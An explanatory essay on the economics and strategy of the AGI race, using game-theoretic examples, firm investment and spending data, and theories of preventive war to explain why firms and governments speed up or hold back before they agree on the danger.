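# How firms and governments act on a future AI capability before they agree whether it is dangerous

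## The problem: advantage can be sought alone, caution needs others

Firms and governments raise money, hire researchers, restrict exports and write safety rules based on what they expect of an anticipated capability, meaning something AI cannot yet do or that nobody yet knows it can do. The anticipated capability that most influences these decisions is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically and militarily important mental tasks. Superintelligence would go further, greatly exceeding people at nearly all such tasks.

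A firm or government planning for a future AI capability estimates how much advantage the capability would give its holder (a belief about power) and how likely and how bad the harm from it would be (a belief about danger). It can pursue the advantage based only on its own belief about power, but caution that slows everyone down depends on what several rivals believe and what they expect of one another.

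### Google and OpenAI in 2015

The founding of OpenAI is a fairly clear example with two firms. By Elon Musk's account, Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, told him in a 2015 conversation about AI that it would bring utopia. Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously, and Page replied by calling him a "specieist", someone who favors humans over digital life-forms. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports this account, which Musk gave in court in April 2026.

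In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, according to a court document reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. In November Altman proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, according to an email that OpenAI later published. The founders announced OpenAI the next month.

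Page's side of this comes only from Musk, who was suing OpenAI and running a competing AI company when he testified. The emails are better evidence because they were written during the events. In September 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind. Part of the danger they saw was that the wrong people would hold the capability, and that fear is a reason to develop it first.

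Google did not slow down. Ten years later its other co-founder, Sergey Brin, was pushing the AI team toward 60-hour weeks to win the AGI race (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). Nobody can say whether Google would have gone slower without OpenAI.

### Four questions

Page and the founders of OpenAI seem to have agreed that powerful AI was coming and would matter enormously, but they disagreed about the danger. It helps to separate four questions: whether a capability will arrive, when it will arrive, how much power it will give, and how dangerous it is. Answering one settles little about the others.

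Whether an AI capability will arrive is a separate question from when. Altman in 2015 treated AI's arrival as close to certain but gave no date. In a November 2026 post described in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" but urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable. Timing matters because a government that expects AGI in twenty years can wait for better evidence of danger, while one that expects it next year has to act on the evidence it has.

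*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of papers from RAND, an American research organization, and the University of Pennsylvania, includes differing views on the power and danger of AGI. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power disarm another or shield itself from attack, so his estimate of the military power it gives a state is fairly low. He still sees a serious danger that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

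Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage both expect danger but draw opposite conclusions about speed. Kreps worries about a long, murky period before AGI in which states misjudge one another, so she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage considers speed dangerous because rivals in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. If one government followed Kreps and another followed Brundage, they could agree that AGI was dangerous and still disagree about whether to slow down.

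People in the public debate also disagree about what the main danger is. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, said on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is trying to build superintelligence without knowing how to do so safely. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover, but he sees a great danger in a few companies controlling the AI through which everyone gets information. Scher might think a slowdown that left only the largest firms in business made AI safer, while LeCun would think it caused the harm he fears.

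### What each course of action requires

To speed up, a firm needs to believe the capability will be powerful and have the money to act on that belief. Its rivals need not share the belief, or even know of it. A strong belief that the capability is dangerous does much less to hold a firm back once the firm expects others to go ahead regardless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model with a critical number of competing firms, above which they all race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

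Joint restraint, meaning that rivals all develop more slowly, or stop, so that risk is lower, needs a good deal more:

- each important rival must think the capability close enough for slowing to matter;
- each must think the danger large compared with the prize;
- each must think that going slower reduces the danger, which Kreps for one doubts;
- each must expect the others to hold back too, and have some way of noticing if they do not.

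One rival that is not convinced of the danger can be enough to undo the restraint of all the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, calculated this risk for a group in which any member can act for all. Each of N agents wants to go ahead with a project only if it is good for everyone, and each estimates its value with some independent random error. The most optimistic estimate therefore decides whether the project goes ahead, whatever the average estimate is. If p is the chance that one agent wrongly judges a harmful project to be beneficial, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the project's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then p is about 16 percent, and with four agents the chance that somebody goes ahead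 is about 50 percent.

If an agreement needs everyone's consent, a single member who thinks it is a bad idea can block it, as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto.

Two of this model's assumptions fit AI firms poorly. It assumes that agents care only about the common good, but firms also want the advantage for themselves, which makes it even more likely that one of them will go ahead. It also assumes that agents make mistakes independently, but AI firms read the same papers and hire from the same pool, so they are more likely to be wrong together and a lone optimist is less likely. Still, the problem can arise without selfish actors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that even actors trying to be responsible will disagree about what is safe.

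The safety rules of Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company building the most capable AI models of its time), now reflect this asymmetry. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a company executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

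The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), ties definite promises of delay to evidence about other companies. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models have contained the risk, it will also delay if needed to match their safety. It makes a weaker promise to strongly consider pausing in other cases. By contrast, a firm can train a larger model without strong evidence about all its competitors.

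### Racing and restraint as a game

Why the expected conduct of others matters so much is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 10. If they go at the same pace, each can expect 5. If one races, developing faster at the expense of safety work, while the other holds back, the racer can expect 8 and the other 2. Racing by either firm also does harm, and the harm falls on both in full. The payoffs to one firm, for a small harm and a large one, are these:

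| The firm | Its rival | Payoff if the harm is 1 | Payoff if the harm is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds back | holds back | 5 | 5 |
| races | holds back | 7 | 4 |
| holds back | races | 1 | −2 |
| races | races | 4 | 1 |

With a harm of 1, the firm does better by racing whether its rival holds back (7 against 5) or races (4 against 1). The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 4, though each would get 5 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is the only Nash equilibrium here, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can do better by changing its own choice alone. A Nash equilibrium is stable in this sense, even when it is bad for everybody.

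If the harm is 4, the firm now prefers to hold back when its rival does (5 against 4), but it still prefers to race when its rival races (1 against −2). This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint racing, and which one the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do. The RAND model of Abraham and colleagues also depends on how the harm compares with the gain from going first.

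With a harm of 4, a firm does better by holding back only if it thinks its rival is more than 75 percent likely to hold back too. If it had three such rivals and treated their choices as independent, it would need about 91 percent confidence in each to be 75 percent sure that all three would hold back.

With the payoffs in the table, both firms of 2015 speed up. The firm that sees almost no harm races whatever its rival does. The rival puts the harm at 4 and would like both to hold back, but it expects the first firm to race, so it will get 1 if it races too and −2 if it holds back.

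Much of this depends on the assumption that the harm is the same whether one firm races or two. If a second racer doubled the harm from 4 to 8, the worried firm would do better to hold back even alone (−2 against −3). So people who disagree about whether one firm should slow down by itself are often disagreeing about how much risk one more racer adds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs and finds that slowing down alone has a partial effect. When one lab slows to the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring.

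Not everyone accepts that the real contest is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* challenges the familiar argument that "if we don't build it, they will", which has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not even in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

In a coordination game, two firms may race even if both are worried. Suppose each privately puts the harm at 4, but firm A thinks firm B puts it at 1. A expects B to race, so A races. Telling A the truth about B does not quite fix this. A must also believe that B knows A is worried, because otherwise A will think B expects a race and will race in response. The same kind of doubt can then arise about whether B knows that A knows B is worried. Common knowledge removes this doubt. It means that everyone knows a fact, everyone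 knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A declaration made in front of everyone can come close to creating common knowledge, while private reassurances usually cannot.

Even when the danger is common knowledge, a firm can sound worried and still race in secret. Abraham and colleagues therefore also ask for verification, a way for each party to check that the others keep their commitments.

### What "agreement" could mean

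People who say that caution must wait for agreement may mean different kinds of agreement. One is scientific consensus. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Many experts are worried, then, but there is far less agreement than on whether smoking causes cancer. More discussion may not close the gap. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people often still disagree about a project after sharing all the facts.

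Agreement among governments is separate from agreement among other groups, and either can exist without the other. Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases where rival states accepted limits because they recognized a common danger. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a general slowdown in AI, while President Trump, Chinese authorities and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed safety fears. Two weeks later, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that it commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development.

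The least demanding kind of agreement is enough overlap to act. In the table, a firm that puts the harm at 1 and a firm that puts it at 4 both do better if both hold back than if both race, so they could sign the same deal. The less worried firm would be tempted to cheat, so the deal would need enforcement, but the firms would not have to settle their disagreement about the danger first. A firm that sees no harm, however, gains nothing from the deal and will refuse it if slowing down leaves it any worse off. There is a hint of such overlap in the survey that Alexander cites, where 72 percent of the researchers wanted AI safety research to get more priority, presumably including some who thought extinction very unlikely.

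### Early action that is cautious

Actors can respond to a capability that does not yet exist by taking precautions instead of racing toward it. A precautionary action involves some sacrifice to guard against a harm that no one has yet established. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described laws that make AI companies disclose more, export controls on chips and the collection of data on AI's effects on jobs as ways to "preserve optionality" while little else was politically possible. Export controls can be hard to classify as precaution or racing, because the same rule that gives safety work more time also holds back a rival, and a government may want it for either reason.

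A firm can take some precautions alone. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards anyway in May 2025, at a cost it considers reasonable. Within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar ones, without any treaty or common rule.

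Anthropic considered uncertainty about the danger reason enough to protect its own models, but said the same uncertainty made "a weak external case" for asking the whole industry to act. A company acting alone may also be unable to achieve the protections Anthropic once planned for more capable models. Anthropic cites the example of RAND's security standard for stopping the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers currently impossible to meet and likely to require help from national security agencies.

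## Why firms commit money before the capability exists, and what that locks in

Firms that want to be ready for AGI have to order chips, electricity and buildings years before they know whether it will arrive or what it will be worth. If they are wrong, they cannot get most of the money back. Such uncertainty normally gives a firm good reason to wait, so the early spending needs explaining.

### What waiting is worth

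Suppose a data center costs 100 and has an equal chance of proving worth 240 or nothing. Its average value is 120, so building it now brings an expected profit of 20. If the firm will learn the value in a year, it can wait and build only if the data center is worth 240. It then has an equal chance of gaining 140 or nothing, for an expected profit of 70, ignoring interest. The extra 50 is the option value of waiting, and all of it comes from avoiding a 50% chance of spending 100 on a failure.

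Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the data center had a 25 percent chance of being worth 480 and was otherwise worthless, building now would still be worth 20 on average, but waiting would be worth 95. On this reasoning, firms should be very patient with a technology as uncertain as AGI.

If a rival may take the whole market during the year of waiting, and building now would prevent this, then waiting in the original example is worth only 70 × (1 − q), where q is the chance of losing the market. That falls below the 20 from building now once q passes about 71 percent, so only a fairly serious threat justifies building early. With a bigger prize, a much smaller threat is enough. If success is worth 400 instead of 240, building now is worth 100 and waiting is worth 150 before counting the rival, so building early is better once q passes one in three. A firm that expects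 AGI to be enormously valuable will therefore spend early even if it thinks a rival is much less likely to take the market.

Firms can also commit in stages. Suppose the firm spends 20 now on land and a power connection, which holds its place in the market, and spends the other 80 only if the news is good. This plan is worth 60, much more than building everything at once, and it beats waiting once the chance of losing the market exceeds 14 percent. A mild worry about rivals can therefore explain why a firm reserves sites and power early, but only a strong worry or a very large prize can explain why it fills those sites with chips before the news arrives.

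### Tan's model of a race with a shared catastrophe

In the example, the most the firm can lose is its 100. AGI might also harm everybody, including firms that had no part in building it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), a finance paper from December 2025, revised in May 2026, argues that this shared risk does not make firms more careful.

Economists had already found that rivalry can make firms move either later or earlier. In a 2002 model by Helen Weeds, which Tan discusses, firms facing enough uncertainty may all hold back, like marathon runners who pace one another and delay the sprint. In other models, firms that fear coming second move earlier and earlier, until being first is worth no more than being second. Tan adds a shared catastrophe cost, a loss that falls on every actor, whichever of them caused it.

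There are two players, and the first to deploy AGI becomes the leader and ends the race. Their expected payoffs are:

- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of AGI if it works as intended, π is the chance that it does, D is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe, and I is the leader's cost of deploying. S is the follower's share of the value, which Tan puts close to zero because the leader would dominate in every field.

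A player deciding whether to deploy first compares the payoff from doing so with the payoff from letting a rival deploy first. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both, so it cancels, and the player deploys once V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. A player with no rival would compare deploying with leaving AGI alone, which has a payoff of zero, and would hold off until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because a player in it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

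Suppose deployment costs 10, with an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 100. If AGI is worth 25 and the follower gets no share of it, the leader can expect 20 from the prize, minus 20 for the risk of catastrophe, minus the 10 it spent, or −10. The follower can expect −20. Each player would rather lead than follow, though both would be better off if nobody deployed. If each player instead loses 200 in a catastrophe, the expected payoffs are −30 and −40, so leading is still better by 10.

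With the same numbers, these are the values AGI must exceed before each decision-maker would deploy it:

| Who decides | Catastrophe costs each player 100 | Catastrophe costs each player 200 |
|---|---|---|
| A player that expects its rival to deploy | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A player with no rival | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Someone deciding for both players | 62.5 | 112.5 |

Doubling the loss from a catastrophe widens the suicide region from 12.5–37.5 to 12.5–62.5. The players deploy no sooner than before, but they now deploy in many more cases where they should expect to lose by it. The last row is higher because a person deciding for both players counts the loss once for each of them. Even a firm that has no rivals and fully understands the danger to itself would deploy too early from everyone else's point of view.

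Tan concludes that "warning shots", limited disasters that might frighten firms into caution, would not have that effect. Such an event would raise everyone's estimate of D, but firms' decisions no longer depend on D. Tan therefore proposes changing the payoffs through liability and a shared prize.

### When the cancellation fails

The catastrophe cancels out of a player's decision only because Tan assigns it the same probability whether the player moves or waits. In effect, Tan assumes that if one player holds back, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system.

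Tan's finding reverses if waiting lowers the total chance of disaster, perhaps because the rival would take longer and do more safety work, or might never deploy at all. A worse catastrophe then makes restraint easier to justify. In the example with AGI worth 25, moving first carries a 20 percent chance of disaster and a payoff of −10. If waiting brought the chance down to 9 percent, the player would expect to lose only 9, so it would wait. When a catastrophe means a loss of 100, as it does here, waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 10 percentage points. That threshold falls to 5 points for a loss of 200 and to 1 point for a loss of 1,000.

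Tan's comparison with nuclear war rests on the same point. A state that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive the war would be, the less tempting the strike. Tan also accepts that a firm would again weigh the full catastrophe if it were sure no rival was close.

The model lets the chance of success rise with time spent on safety research, but it compares leader and follower at a single moment, so it leaves out the research that a delay would allow. Tan does not estimate the value of the option to wait, leaving that for later work. It would be strange for a firm in the middle of a ten-year building program to treat every day as the last day of the race, and the model fits that last day much better than the years of investment before it.

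A firm may instead believe that its rival's system is more dangerous than its own. Suppose it puts the chance of disaster at 30 percent for the rival's system and 20 percent for its own. If a catastrophe costs 100 and moving first brings a gain of 10, the firm expects to lose 30 by waiting and 10 by moving, so moving first is better by 20. If a catastrophe costs 200, moving first is better by 30, so the worse the catastrophe, the stronger the firm's incentive to move first. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman. OpenAI's founders thought about Google in much the same way in 2015. Rival firms can all reason this way at once, because each can believe it is the safest even though they cannot all be right.

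A warning shot could therefore matter more than Tan allows. It would change the risks a firm weighs if the firm came to believe that its own system was the dangerous one, or that its rivals were about to stop. But if each firm concluded that only the others were careless, they would all speed up.

The assumption that the winner takes everything is also open to doubt. If the follower kept 30 percent of the value, AGI would have to be worth more than 31, up from 12.5, before a player rushed to deploy it. With an equal split, nobody would rush at any value. So far, AI firms have been able to fall behind and recover. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that in October 2026 Alphabet's Google tried to use a new model to counter the impression that it had fallen behind. Its chief executive said the model was again "leading at the frontier". AGI may be different,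 but nobody has evidence of that yet.

### What the largest firms are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. These totals include ordinary investment such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI drives most of the growth. The companies' plans for the whole of 2026 also grew during the year:

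| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |

Spending in 2027 will probably be higher still. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian news report, cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion, about $163 billion more than the companies' own cash flow would cover. Alphabet already spends more cash than it takes in. Its free cash flow was negative $5.9 billion in the second quarter, the first negative quarter in its 22 years as a public company, and about negative $9 billion in the third. It still plans to invest significantly more in 2027.

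Executives mostly explain this early spending by the risk of being late. Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, said in October, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed in April to strong demand for its products. The Chinese-language market report that quotes him, 劉's *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, says the companies share the belief that investing too little is far more deadly than investing too much.

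None of these reasons requires a belief in AGI. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, so a good part of the new capacity serves customers who already want it. The spending is therefore a poor measure of how strongly executives believe in AGI. But the same chips and buildings would be useful if AGI arrived, so a firm can prepare for it while using current sales to justify the spending to shareholders.

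Porat's point about timing depends on how long infrastructure takes to build. A large data center commonly takes one to three years, and new power plants and grid connections can take longer. In April 2026 Samsung expected the shortage of memory chips for AI to get worse in 2027, according to Techzine's *Quarterly results*. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Companies respond by ordering far ahead. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of them extending past 2031.

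A shortage can make waiting worthless even if no rival is about to win the market. In the data center example, the 71 percent would then include the chance that someone else has bought the chips or the electricity by next year. Each early order also lengthens the queue, which gives other firms a reason to order earlier.

### How early spending becomes hard to reverse

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described why societies often try to control a technology too late, a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*. By the time people can see the harm, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

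Collingridge also looked for signs that a technology would be hard to correct. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialized infrastructure. AI data centers have all of these. Collingridge, who drew on cases such as nuclear power, noticed that energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and built power stations to meet it. Consumers then used more electricity because it was available, which seemed to prove the forecast right. Something similar could happen with AI, since a company with a half-empty data center has a strong reason to cut prices and put AI into more of its products.

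Heavy investment may make firms easier to regulate but much harder to stop, because it leaves them with sunk capital, money they have spent and cannot recover. Before the firm in the example builds its data center, it expects a profit of 20, so a safety rule that costs it 25 would make it abandon the project. Once it has spent the 100, it still expects income of 120, so it would accept the same rule rather than close. A ban would have cost it 20 before it built but would now cost it 120, which gives it six times as much reason to fight one.

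Borrowing adds to the pressure. Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*, in The Daily Upside, reports that the rating agency Moody's puts the direct debt of six companies at about $460 billion. Alphabet and Microsoft could carry their share through a slow year without much trouble, but the same slowdown could threaten Oracle, which one agency rates a single notch above junk.

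Shareholders have their own reasons to dislike a slowdown. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars when their leaders called for slower development in September 2026. AI stocks fell that week. Martin also cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of US economic output in 2027, which would give the government a stake in keeping it going.

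Investors worry about overspending as well as falling behind, according to CNA. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 10 percent after it reported its cash burn in October, and by more than 7 percent in July, when it raised its spending plans. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale, so he could still choose to wait despite the prospect of a trillion-dollar listing.

Customers are a weaker obstacle to a slowdown than investors. Google Cloud has signed multi-year deals with banks, retailers and security firms, which would object strongly if their AI services disappeared. But a pause in developing more capable models would leave the current ones running, and the data centers could keep earning money from them. Investors would have more reason to object because they have paid for growth.

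All these groups can press governments to leave the industry alone. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the benefits of a new technology tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are delayed and spread over everyone. The people who benefit therefore organize sooner, and they also influence what everyone else believes about the danger. The article cites research on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how many fish can safely be caught and political pressure favors the most optimistic estimate.

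The same article argues that control does not always come too late. Governments made manufacturers cut car pollution after millions of dirty cars were already on the road. Nuclear power and aviation became fairly safe partly because the danger was confined to a limited number of facilities, or to standardized designs, run by competent organizations. The article counts AI among the harder cases because the term covers so many different things. But training the most capable models is a narrower activity that needs very large data centers, which are difficult to hide. The high capital costs that worried Collingridge could make this part of the industry easier to inspect.

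### When the prospect of regulation speeds things up

A firm may also hurry because it expects a government to step in. Suppose a group of AI chips costs 100 and earns 40 a year for five years, but the firm expects a ban on using the chips to begin in three years. If it buys now, it earns 120 before the ban, for a profit of 20. If it waits a year, it earns only 80 and loses 20. The expected ban removes the value of waiting, just as a rival would. If the ban were only two years away, the firm would lose money even by buying now, so it would not buy.

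Economists have studied this kind of rush in fossil fuels, where they call it the green paradox. Hans-Werner Sinn argued in 2008 that climate policy could raise emissions for a while. If the owner of an oil field expects governments to restrict sales later, the owner has reason to sell more now, which lowers the price and encourages people to burn more oil.

Energy prices do seem to respond to the prospect of a climate law before it passes. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, used a betting market on whether a US climate bill would pass in 2009 or 2010. On days when the bill became more likely to pass, the price of oil for future delivery fell, especially for the most distant delivery dates. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption by 2 percent at the time. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*,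 studied coal prices when the same effort collapsed in the Senate. He estimates that the expectation of a law may already have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, a small amount next to US emissions of several billion tons a year. Norman and Schlenker also note that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened around the time of the collapse, which makes Lemoine's price changes harder to interpret.

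Evidence about quantities and investment is more mixed. In *Should we be worried about the green paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) studied the years between the announcement and the start of US limits on acid rain. Coal prices fell, as the theory predicts, but power plants did not switch to dirtier coal, and there was only some evidence that they burned more coal. Market conditions and other regulations largely prevented the paradox.

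Two studies of how firms invested after the 2015 Paris climate agreement differ in their findings. Adolfsen, Heissel and colleagues, in *Burn now or never?*, find that the fossil fuel firms most exposed to climate change invested 30 to 40 percent more than those less exposed, mainly in extracting more fuel. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023), in *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment*, find that climate policy reduced oil and gas investment by 6.5 percent between 2015 and 2019. Both teams measure a firm's exposure by how much managers and analysts talk about climate in calls with investors. Adolfsen and colleagues compare fossil fuel firms with one another, while Bogmans and colleagues use firms outside the energy industry as their control group. Adolfsen and colleagues object to that control group because oil prices dropped around 2015, which hurt oil firms and helped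 most others. The two findings are partly compatible, because the most exposed firms could have invested more than their peers while the industry as a whole cut back.

Bogmans and colleagues also explain why theory allows both results. Oil in the ground is a fixed stock, so an owner who may not be able to sell it later has reason to sell it now. But a drilling platform takes many years to pay for itself, so an owner who expects demand to fall builds fewer of them. In simulations by Nico Bauer and colleagues, summarized in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Triggers Divestment from Coal*, investors begin leaving coal power ten years before a carbon price starts, which cuts emissions by 5 to 20 percent. Similar opposing effects appear when firms expect better technology instead of regulation. In the model in *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026), firms that expect more productive renewable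 energy extract fossil fuels slightly faster but invest less in fossil fuel equipment, and emissions hardly change.

AI has elements of both cases. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a firm can buy them, train a model and recover its money before a distant rule takes effect. Power plants and data center buildings last for decades, so the prospect of strict limits should discourage firms from building them. A vague promise to regulate AI in ten years would therefore do little to slow chip purchases and might speed them up, while a fixed date two years away could discourage both kinds of investment. If the rule exempted existing models, firms would have a strong reason to finish as many as possible before the deadline. Adolfsen and colleagues advise governments to leave little time between announcing a climate policy and enforcing it. That advice seems even more apt for AI, because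 firms can train a new model in a few months.

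## Why governments act on what a rival might build

A firm that loses the race for AGI may go out of business, but the law still protects its owners from the winner. No higher authority protects a state from its rivals, so a government has to consider what a rival with AGI could force it to accept. Even if neither side wants a war, the government may act against the rival early, as several governments have done against nuclear weapons programs.

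### The security dilemma

One reason is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Suppose a government trains an AI model to find weaknesses in its own computer networks. The same model could find weaknesses in a neighbor's networks, so the neighbor builds one too, and the first government takes this as a sign of hostility. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, called such a process a spiral. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that it can drive states into competition and even war although they want only security and their goals are compatible.

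Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, named two conditions that make the dilemma milder. The first is that defense has the advantage over attack, so a state can make itself safe without becoming able to conquer anyone. The second is that defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, so a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only the defensive kind. If neither condition holds, even states that want peace have good reason to arm and to fear one another.

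AI seems to do badly on the second condition. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the papers by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military AI are almost impossible to tell apart, and that inspections thorough enough to distinguish them could expose military and industrial secrets. Whether AI favors attack or defense is less clear. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting would help the defender in a land war, because attackers must cross open ground. But he thinks a state that could find every intruder in its systems while disabling its enemy's command networks might gain a large advantage in attack, at least for a while.

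### The commitment problem

States may also fight when they understand each other perfectly. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the puzzle that states go to war even though both sides lose something by fighting, and so should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning all of it and loses 10 in the fighting, so war is worth 40 to each. Any split that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war. Either state could get as much as 60, since the other would do no worse with 40 than by fighting.

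Now suppose the rival may build AGI, after which it would win a war 80 percent of the time. War would then be worth 70 to the rival, so the most it could credibly concede would fall to 30. It could promise today to keep conceding 60, but nobody could enforce that promise once it was stronger, which is known as the commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a costly war, but both know the guarantee would become worthless, so the declining state may attack first.

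Setting aside how the two states divide the stake today, the first state gets 40 by fighting now. By waiting, it can hope for 60 if power stays even and 30 if power shifts to the rival. Waiting is therefore worth 60 − 30p, where p is the chance of a shift, and this falls below 40 once p is more than two-thirds. A government would attack at the same point whether it thought AGI dangerous or perfectly safe, because it fears what the rival will demand.

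Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces several kinds of war to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. Speed matters because a rising state can offset a slow shift with a series of concessions, but it can concede only so much at once. Such shifts often begin with a decision to arm. If the other state can see that decision being made, it may be able to prevent it by threatening to attack. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in work discussed by Political Violence at a Glance, find that war becomes a real risk when a state cannot be sure what its rival is building. This is worrying for AI because a trained model is much easier to hide than the data center that produced it.

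### When a preventive attack is most likely

A preventive attack is force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. RAND researchers led by Zachary Burdette studied when the race for AGI might provoke one. Their framework, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarizes, has four variables. Each can change the result of the example:

| RAND's variable | Change to the example | Attack pays if the chance of a shift exceeds |
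|---|---|---|
| (none) | none | 67% |
| How power is expected to shift | the stronger rival would concede only 10 | 40% |
| How well an attack would work | one attack in five fails, leaving the attacker with 10 | 87% |
| What an attack would cost | fighting costs the attacker another 10 | attack never pays |
| Whether conflict with the rival is inevitable | there is an even chance that the stronger rival would still concede 60 | attack never pays |

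The shift in power can vary in speed and duration as well as size. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that has fallen behind can expect to catch up. If AGI could improve itself and its owner could put it to use very quickly, that state might never catch up.

How well an attack would work depends partly on the target. Destroying a few essential data centers might cripple a project, but destroying one of many would achieve little, so RAND suggests dispersing and hardening data centers. An attack also risks retaliation and general war. Finally, a government that expects war or intolerable demands from its rival anyway has less to lose by fighting early.

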